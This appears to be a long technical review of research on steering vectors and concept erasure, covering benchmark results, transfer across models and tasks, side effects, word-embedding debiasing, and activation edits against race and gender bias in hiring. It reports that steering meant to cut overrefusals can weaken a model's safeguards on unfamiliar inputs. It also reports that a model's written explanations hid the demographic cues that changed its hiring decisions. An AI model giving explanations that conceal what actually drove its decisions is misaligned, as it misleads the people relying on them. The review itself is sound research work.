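Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as happens when a vector makes the model write only about bridges. Every method that needed training data got 144 examples per concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions. For prompting, they had a language model write a suitable prompt for each concept. The scores below are averages over the two layers tested in each model.

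| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

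Prompting and fine-tuning clearly outperformed steering. The usual steering vector, the difference of means, scored a third as much as prompting on the smaller model and less than a quarter as much on the larger one. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, but steering did not improve. Two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, but one would expect this trend because a more capable model follows instructions better, which does not help a fixed vector.

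Ordinary steering vectors score low partly because of how researchers find them. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the desired answers more likely. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, while a vector trained only to make the desired answers more likely scored just 0.03.

AXBENCH also evaluates only one short answer per instruction, so it doesn't test situations in which steering might have an advantage. A model can drift away from its instructions over a long conversation, and a user can write a prompt that overrides them. A steering vector stays in place in both cases.

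### The case for sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They raised the autoencoders' scores on Gemma-2-9B to more than three times what Wu and colleagues had found, roughly matching LoRA.

The biggest change was that the labels came from forum users instead of a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active elsewhere. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

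They also changed the edit, fixing a feature's activity at a chosen value instead of adding its vector, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They used 20 instructions to choose the value separately for each feature. They present this as a departure from AXBENCH, although Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Results changed little when they used features that are active on fewer tokens, or when they left out the check on a feature's influence.

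AXBENCH starts with a set of concepts and tests how well each method can produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and tested only concepts that matched one well. They compared their results with LoRA's earlier score on the original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, possibly because the labels were simpler. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some features steer well, but much weaker evidence that a sparse autoencoder can steer towards any concept a developer needs. Prompting still scored higher than steering, and the same approach failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

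Their sample outputs also show that the scoring can be generous. When a feature for alcohol was switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. When steered towards dinosaurs, it suggested "Jurassic Jigs" to a user who wanted names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Both answers scored 1.5 out of 2. The judge could also be too strict. It gave no credit for the concept "training" to an answer that kept repeating the word "hypertrophy". Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

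### From one model to another

Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three methods uses contrast pairs, so the results don't directly measure the vectors discussed so far. They do test the common assumption that a method that works in one transformer will work in another.

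Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A model given "hot, cold; big, small; fast" will usually continue with "slow" because it has inferred the task from the examples. A *function vector* is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on such prompts, and a *task vector* is the activation at one layer. Researchers insert either vector while the model reads a prompt with no examples, then check whether it still performs the task.

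Da Silva and colleagues tested eleven tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation, and compared the results with the model's accuracy when given five examples. With the default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A long search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Some failures conflicted with the assumption behind function vectors that a handful of heads carry the task. For capital cities in one Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving until it included half of all heads.

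The third method, DoLa, is meant to make models more factual. It compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B model from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, right and wrong answers gained probability at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to distinguish them.

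They found no reliable way to predict from a model's size, architecture or training whether a method would work on it. A developer who wants to use one of these methods on a new model has to test it on that model.

### From one task to another

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the ordinary difference of means to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward 36 traits of writing style. For each trait, they searched for the layer and strength at which the text expressed the trait most while staying coherent.

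Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capital letters for emphasis, and formal and informal tone steered well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and the third person were among the worst in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works well for styles that models already use often and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the vector is applied with equal strength at every token. Other traits depended on the model. Emojis worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, while onomatopoeia worked well only in Llama.

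They had extracted and tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When they used the same vectors for summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers carried over badly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of this change may come from the scoring, since a different language model judged the summaries and emails on a different scale.

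Users often want several traits at once. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors in four ways: adding them after making them perpendicular, applying each at a different layer, averaging them with separate strengths, and averaging them at equal length. With every method, the model expressed the traits less well as the number of vectors grew, and each method needed new tuning for each setting. Geometry explains some of the difficulty. Averaging four perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves each trait with a quarter of its original push. Adding them at full strength avoids this but makes the total edit twice as large as a single vector, which can make the text less coherent.

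### Side effects

A vector that works may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call this *entanglement* and measure it on 17 datasets, covering areas such as reasoning, hallucination, social bias, political views and flattery. They steer one behaviour, record how far the score on every dataset outside that area moves, and compute

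$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering. If one of four scores moves by 10 points and the others stay put, the entanglement is 5. Squaring removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental loss. That makes sense as a measure of precision, but it isn't a measure of harm.

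One study tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering hardly changed reasoning, where entanglement (the measure of side effects) stayed below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours such as flattering the user or favouring certain brands. A developer who checks a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks would therefore miss most of the side effects.

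The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, one edit that reduced implicit bias made explicit bias worse. The intended effects were uneven too. Steering against bias improved scores by less than 20%, perhaps because the models already did well. In Gemma, four of the five methods for steering against hallucination made it worse on balance, since their ratios of effectiveness to entanglement were negative and entanglement can't be negative.

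Siu and colleagues found that two precautions helped. By default, they discarded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried *conditional steering*, which applies the edit only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. This usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, but it worked badly for bias, probably because questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary questions.

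Fine-tuning also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on harmless data made it less fair or less safe. They did not run the same tests on fine-tuning or prompting, so we can't tell from their figures which of the three methods is the most precise.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, the fourth test for a clean direction, into three kinds. *General specificity* means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means behaviours closely related to the target stay the same. *Robust specificity* means those related behaviours also stay the same on inputs unlike the ones used to build the vector.

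Their example is a model that refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering reduced these mistaken refusals in all four models. Steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the difference of means raised the share of such requests it answered from 68% to 100%. The models mostly kept their general abilities. The one clear exception was Qwen, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by 29 percentage points when it was steered with a vector trained directly on the desired answers. The results on robust specificity were worse, and they show that steering with a benign purpose can weaken a model's safeguards even when the usual checks find nothing wrong.

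The usual checks are narrow. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, including AXBENCH. Eight checked fluency or general ability, two checked closely related behaviours, and none checked whether those behaviours held up on unfamiliar inputs.

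## What happened when the gender direction was removed from word embeddings?

The first large test of editing a concept by its direction was on word embeddings. In 2016, one group removed a gender direction from a widely used embedding, and the edited embedding did well on the group's checks. In 2019, two other researchers ran different checks and found that most of the bias was still there.

Word embeddings are about the easiest case for removing a direction, because the edit changes a table of numbers once and there are no later layers whose output could change as a result.

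### Finding the direction and removing it

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The title comes from the embedding's answer to an analogy question. They collected ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences did not point in exactly the same direction, partly because words have several meanings ("man" is also a verb). But their first principal component explained most of the variation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction $g$.

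They also checked whether such a direction tracks what people regard as stereotypes. Crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female various occupations are, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the simpler direction from "he" to "she".

Their method, *hard debiasing*, has two steps. The first, *neutralising*, applies to every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse" but not "mother". It removes the part of the word's vector that lies along the gender direction, then scales the vector back to length 1.

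*Equalising* applies to gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the non-gender part of each vector with the average of the two parts, then places the words at equal distances on either side of zero along $g$. After both steps, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather".

To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best "she is to X as he is to Y" analogies before and after it. The share that most crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The search could not return "doctor" itself, the restriction that Nissim and colleagues criticised. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points, so the edit seemed to do little damage.

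Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They called this *indirect bias*, and measured gender's share of the similarity between two words by how much their cosine falls when the direction is gone:

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{\cos(w, v) - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{\cos(w, v)}$$

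Here $w_\perp$ is $w$ without its gender component. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, the occupations closest to "softball" included "infielder" and "major leaguer", and "receptionist" had moved down the list. The researchers had no independent measure of an embedding's indirect bias, so they could report only promising examples.

### What stayed behind

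Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to separate gender out during training instead. They trained a version of GloVe, another common embedding, to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users could then drop.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both debiased embeddings. They labelled words as male or female by their projection on the gender direction in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. Then they tried to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

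In one experiment, they had an algorithm sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters by distance, without seeing the labels. In another, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned male before the removal, and correlated this count with the word's own original projection onto the gender direction, first for the general vocabulary and then for a list of professions.

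| Test | Original word2vec | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

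The last experiment used the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. For a word $w$ and two sets of names $A$ and $B$, it computes

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{average}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{average}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

and then compares the totals for two sets of words, such as career words and family words. Gonen and Goldberg used male and female first names, because the debiasing methods had already dealt with words like "he" and "girl". The names still had significantly different associations with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts. This held in both embeddings, though for science and the arts after hard debiasing the p-value was only just below 0.05.

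A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding has only three axes, for gender (female is negative), caring work and technical work:

- nurse: (−0.4, 0.9, 0.1)
- receptionist: (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2)
- engineer: (0.4, 0.1, 0.9)

Neutralising sets the first number to zero. "Nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.99 both before and after the edit, because they also share the caring axis. The cosine of "nurse" and "engineer" rises only from 0.02 to 0.22, so sorting the three words by distance still puts the two female-leaning words together. Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measure of indirect bias doesn't identify this problem, since it attributes only about 0.1% of the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" to gender.

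Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it. They are concerned about harm from systems such as a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions. Such a classifier could discriminate without using the gender direction, by learning to favour technical words over words about caring.

Their figures probably overstate how much *stereotype* was left. The most female words on their list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". Such words would cluster by topic even in an embedding without stereotypes. But this matters little to someone who wants to hide gender from a classifier, because the classifier can use topic to predict gender.

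### Removing more than one direction

One possible remedy is to remove more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this on three embeddings in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removing the principal components of the word-pair differences one after another. They distinguish *direct bias*, a neutral word's projection on the gender direction, from *associative bias*, which they measure with WEAT.

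Removing the first component almost eliminated direct bias, which is close to true by definition because that component is the usual choice of gender direction. Associative bias rose and fell unpredictably as more components were removed, and no single component accounted for it. The words' nearest neighbours also changed more with each removal. Removing more directions derived from the same word pairs therefore damages the embedding without reliably removing the associations.

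Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had earlier learned the directions from data. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction of its weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Removing ten learned directions cut a new linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%.

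After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters no longer matched gender, and none of the three association tests was significant. But a small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions, but this was partly a product of their method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if both groups have the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so if the means are the same, both groups get the same average score. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a concept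 with two values, provided it is the right one.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that ablating the difference-of-means direction once hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbs the other words less. Nullspace projection scored better on WEAT, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so it is doubtful that the extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender.

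The LEACE method itself, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

$W$ rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. Of all the edits that multiply by a matrix, add a constant, and make the group means equal, this one moves the vectors the least on average.

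Hard debiasing left so much gender information behind because the difference between "he" and "she" is not the same as the difference between the average male-leaning word and the average female-leaning word. In the three-word example, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" minus "engineer" is (−0.8, 0.75, −0.75), which lies mostly along the two work axes. Ablating that direction turns "nurse" into about (0.02, 0.51, 0.49) and "engineer" into (−0.02, 0.49, 0.51). This removes gender, along with nearly everything else that distinguished the two words. The damage is much smaller in a real embedding, which has hundreds of dimensions and thousands of words. But wherever gender is correlated with occupation, erasing gender also removes some information about occupation, and the more completely gender is erased, the more of that information is lost.

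### The limits of linear erasure

A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when the men's and women's vectors have equal means. Suppose that along some direction half the women's vectors have a projection of −1 and half +1, while all the men's have 0. Both means are zero, yet the rule "far from zero means female" classifies every vector correctly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

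The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained on that same data must perform at chance, so its failure is not evidence that a probe would fail on new data. A difference of means will therefore always pass the completeness test for a clean direction if the test uses a linear probe and the original data. A meaningful test needs new examples or a stronger classifier.

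A further gap concerns groups within the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender can be unreadable across all biographies and still be readable among nurses alone. He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in many cases. Suppose the data contain only nurses and engineers, and that within each profession women and men have the same mean vector. Let $a$ be the share of women who are nurses and $b$ the share of men who are. Then

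$$\text{mean}_{\text{women}} - \text{mean}_{\text{men}} = (a - b)\,(\text{mean}_{\text{nurses}} - \text{mean}_{\text{engineers}})$$

Suppose women and men have the same mean representation within each of two professions, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. The overall difference between the women's and men's means is then 0.8 times the difference between the two professions' means. It is zero only if the professions also have the same mean, in which case no linear classifier can tell the professions apart. One can therefore hide gender overall or within each profession, but doing both means giving up predicting the profession.

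He and colleagues tested this with image models. They used LEACE to erase attributes from the embeddings of celebrity photographs, but linear classifiers could still detect the attributes within groups in all four models. With chest X-rays, classifiers could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative method erases the attribute within each group but leaves the information that the diagnosis itself provides about it.

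### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in use?

Biased vectors matter mainly because other programs use them, such as coreference systems, which work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, and a system should do equally well with "she". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system that Zhao and colleagues trained scored 30.2 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. The gap was 15.7 points with hard-debiased vectors and 20.5 with gender-neutral GloVe, or 16.1 without the gender coordinate. So hard debiasing roughly halved the bias in this task, even though it leaves most of the clusters in place. That makes sense, because the task depends on the direct link between "he" or "she" and occupations, which hard debiasing removes.

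Linear erasure has also helped in a more realistic task. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies represented by BERT, an early transformer from Google. A classifier predicted each person's profession, and bias was measured as the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified the right one. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could detect gender from those vectors, and raised accuracy to only 78.1%.

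These results compare a few embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) looked for a general relationship between embeddings' WEAT scores and the bias of systems trained on them. They made embeddings more or less biased, by changing the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart, and trained coreference and hate-speech detection systems on them. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation. The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec vectors, where the correlation was moderate. They left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the systems, but this fits poorly with the coreference results of Zhao and colleagues.

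Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. One WEAT test was about mathematics and the arts, while the coreference sentences were about jobs. When they took the word lists from the coreference test, the correlation for gender rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, matching the lists helped little, and the correlations stayed between −0.14 and 0.33. Even in coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about ten points.

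Similarly, a measure of bias in language models had correlated strongly with bias in use, but *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation almost disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the measure used a different dataset from the task. Bias in the vectors seems to predict bias in a system only when both are measured on nearly the same words in nearly the same role.

The evidence for current models is mixed and less direct. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early negative results came from fixed word vectors and tasks such as coreference, which differ greatly from the decisions people now hand to language models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that four models' gender bias when continuing a sentence correlated at 0.94 or more with their bias when prompted to answer a question about it. This shows that the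 bias survives a change of prompt, but both measurements came from the models' outputs on the same sentences, so the study does not measure the geometry of the vectors.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared two tasks that were further apart. In one, eight models estimated a person's social status from a Chilean surname. In the other, they scored applicants whose files were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to indicate high status than common ones, but its applicant scores hardly differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but Gemini's results show that a model can hold a strong association and make no detectable use of it.

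### What carries over to transformers

The theorem about group means applies to any set of vectors, including a transformer's activations. In any such set, hiding an attribute overall can also conflict with hiding it within groups, and a nonlinear classifier may recover what a linear one cannot.

Hard debiasing relies on a fixed list of gender-neutral words, which works for embeddings but not for transformers. In an embedding, "nurse" has one vector, and any gender in it is a stereotype. But in a transformer, the activation for "nurse" in "My brother is a nurse" should encode male gender, because "brother" establishes it. Ablating the gender direction there removes that fact along with the stereotype, and no fixed list of words can separate the two in running text.

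The nonlinear feed-forward parts of a transformer's later layers may recover gender from a pattern that no linear probe can detect, and attention can bring it back from unedited tokens. An edit at one layer also changes the activations at every later layer, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when used together. *LEACE* therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, fits another eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer.

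The paper tested this procedure by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect, so the model evidently relies on this information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, and the extra increase probably came from damage to other features. Using only the older method would have led to an overestimate of how much parts of speech matter to the model.

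An embedding has no behaviour, so Gonen and Goldberg could only test what information was left in it. A transformer may hold information that it doesn't use, or doesn't use at the layer where a probe finds it. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, although probes read it best at earlier layers. Researchers therefore have to check a model's hiring decisions directly, because an edit might make them fairer even if it leaves gender readable, and might fail to do so even if it hides gender from every linear probe.

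## Can social bias be edited out of a transformer, and does the edit carry over to new settings?

Researchers can test a language model's hiring decisions for bias by changing only the name on an application and seeing whether the decision changes. In 2025, two groups used this test to find out whether editing a model's activations makes its decisions fairer. Both edits reduced bias in the settings they were fitted on, but only one did so consistently in new settings.

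### Race in two small models

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B for yes-or-no decisions on made-up university and job applicants. Each university applicant's profile included a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested one of four racial groups.

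The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the same qualifications are presented with a name from each of four groups, counting yes as 100 and no as 0. It is 0 if all four names get the same answer and 50 if two get a yes and two get a no. Gemma averaged 13.5 on admissions, where it accepted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names.

Instructions against discrimination made things worse. One raised Gemma's bias score for hiring by 137%, and several others made the model reject every applicant. A model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score of 0, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

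Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search to look for a *subspace*, the space spanned by several directions. If one applicant is called Connor and another Lakesha, the researchers run the model on Lakesha's profile but replace the part of the activation in a candidate subspace with the same part from Connor's run. If the subspace encodes only race, the model should answer as it would for Lakesha's qualifications under Connor's name. Training adjusts the subspace to make this happen as often as possible.

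In Gemma, this happened for up to 85% of test pairs, at the last token of the prompt in layer 10. The subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, about a quarter, so it was much larger than a single race direction.

To remove the bias, they replaced the part of each applicant's representation that lay in the subspace with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring, while its acceptance rates rose by only 5 and 2 percentage points. Deleting the subspace reduced bias more in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions and did not help with hiring.

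They also tested, in three new settings, a subspace fitted on admissions. The last column of the table shows a control edit, which deleted a random subspace in the first two rows and averaged the whole activation in the third.

| New setting for Gemma | Bias score before | After averaging race | Change in acceptance rate | Bias score after control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points | 4.0 |
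| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points | 6.5 |
| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points | 5.1 |

The bias score fell in all three settings, but the edit looks successful only for hiring. With the bulleted list, the edited model accepted fewer than 4% of applicants. When race was stated outright, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as editing only the race subspace. Even for hiring, deleting a random subspace achieved about 70% of the improvement.

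### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks edited four larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters each. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

These instructions seemed to work with short prompts, where the gaps in interview rates were small. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its office locations and the description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The bias appeared in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as in the four models the researchers could edit. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's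 decision changed with the applicant's race or gender for 63 résumés, but its explanations never mentioned either.

Models differ in which group they favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models with over 24,000 paired job postings each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. A steering vector that pushes every applicant the same way could therefore reduce bias in one model and increase it in another. Karvonen and Marks's affine edit to the midpoint avoids this problem.

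The researchers computed one direction for race and one for gender from short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. A language model wrote the scenarios, which contained no real résumés or company descriptions. The researchers then used these directions to edit the models' internal representations at every token and layer. In Mistral Small, which had the largest racial gap, the gap fell from 11.6 points to 0.6. Across all four models and every setting, the remaining gaps were below 2.5 points and usually below 1.

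The directions also worked when an applicant's college was the only sign of race. Without the edit, applicants who listed a historically Black college such as Howard got more interviews than those who listed Georgetown or Emory, by up to 7.6 points on average. The edit reduced this gap to about 2 points or less. This is the best evidence here that the edit carries over to new settings, because neither the cue nor the surrounding text resembled the scenarios used to find the directions.

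These figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, but its average gender gap was 0.7 points. Each rate comes from about 220 decisions, so some of this variation is probably chance, but an employer would use only one instruction.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also changed the share of applicants who got interviews, which rose from 54% to 67% for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase. Black applicants had an interview rate of 59% before the edit, so raising white applicants to the same rate would have brought the overall rate only to 59%. The edit also made the model more lenient towards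 everyone.

### Why did one edit carry over better?

Part of the difference comes from the measure. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every applicant whose answer depends on the name. Karvonen and Marks compared average rates, a more forgiving test because changes can cancel out across applicants. On that test, Nguyen and Tan's hiring edit looks much better than its 38% suggests, since it cut the gap between the most and least accepted groups from 7.5 points to 1.5, a reduction of 80%. But the choice of measure doesn't explain why the edited Gemma rejected nearly everyone when the profile was formatted as a bulleted list.

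The most likely explanation for that is how they found the subspace. Their training rewards anything that changes the answer in the right way, at the token just before the answer. With 500 dimensions, the subspace can easily include part of how Gemma reaches a yes or no for that particular prompt. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions from average activations over whole texts, without using the model's decisions.

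The choice of layers and tokens probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, so later layers can still retrieve the applicant's name from the earlier tokens. Editing every token at every layer makes this much harder.

Finally, the models differ in size by a factor of about four to fourteen. Nguyen and Tan attribute LLaMA's poor results to its weaker representation of race, since swapping the subspace worked for at most 72% of pairs in that model. Their small models also reacted erratically to prompts even before any edit. Nobody has tried both methods on the same model, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. Running Karvonen and Marks's edit on Gemma 2B with the bulleted profiles would be an easy first test.

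### Side effects of steering against bias

Steering a model to change its social bias can also reduce its general ability. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported an early test of 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen because they seemed related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. General ability held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. These results apply only to that model and its autoencoder.

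The experiment measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one question, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model is asked who was driving. The right answer is that one can't tell, but a biased model picks a name.

One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because the model focused more on gender. The change also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature was not especially active in texts about age. Political features had similar off-target effects. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers on immigration by 22 points, while a feature about immigration shifted them by only 4.

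Two other features, for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives, lowered bias on all nine social dimensions in BBQ. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the questions. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. These two plausibly had the broadest benefits because an even-handed model would more often say it can't tell who was driving. But that is a general habit of answering cautiously, so it gives little evidence that bias itself has a direction. In a small experiment on the political questions, Anthropic also found that prompting was about as precise as steering.

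Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, asked whether steering vectors fitted on the BBQ bias test also reduce bias on other tests. They made eight vectors for Mistral 7B, one per kind of bias, using 300 contrast pairs for each. Both texts in a pair had the same question, but one ended in a less stereotyped answer. Accuracy on new BBQ questions rose by 12.8 points on average. On CLEAR-Bias, which uses adversarial prompts to provoke stereotyped answers, the share of non-stereotyped answers rose by 8.3 points.

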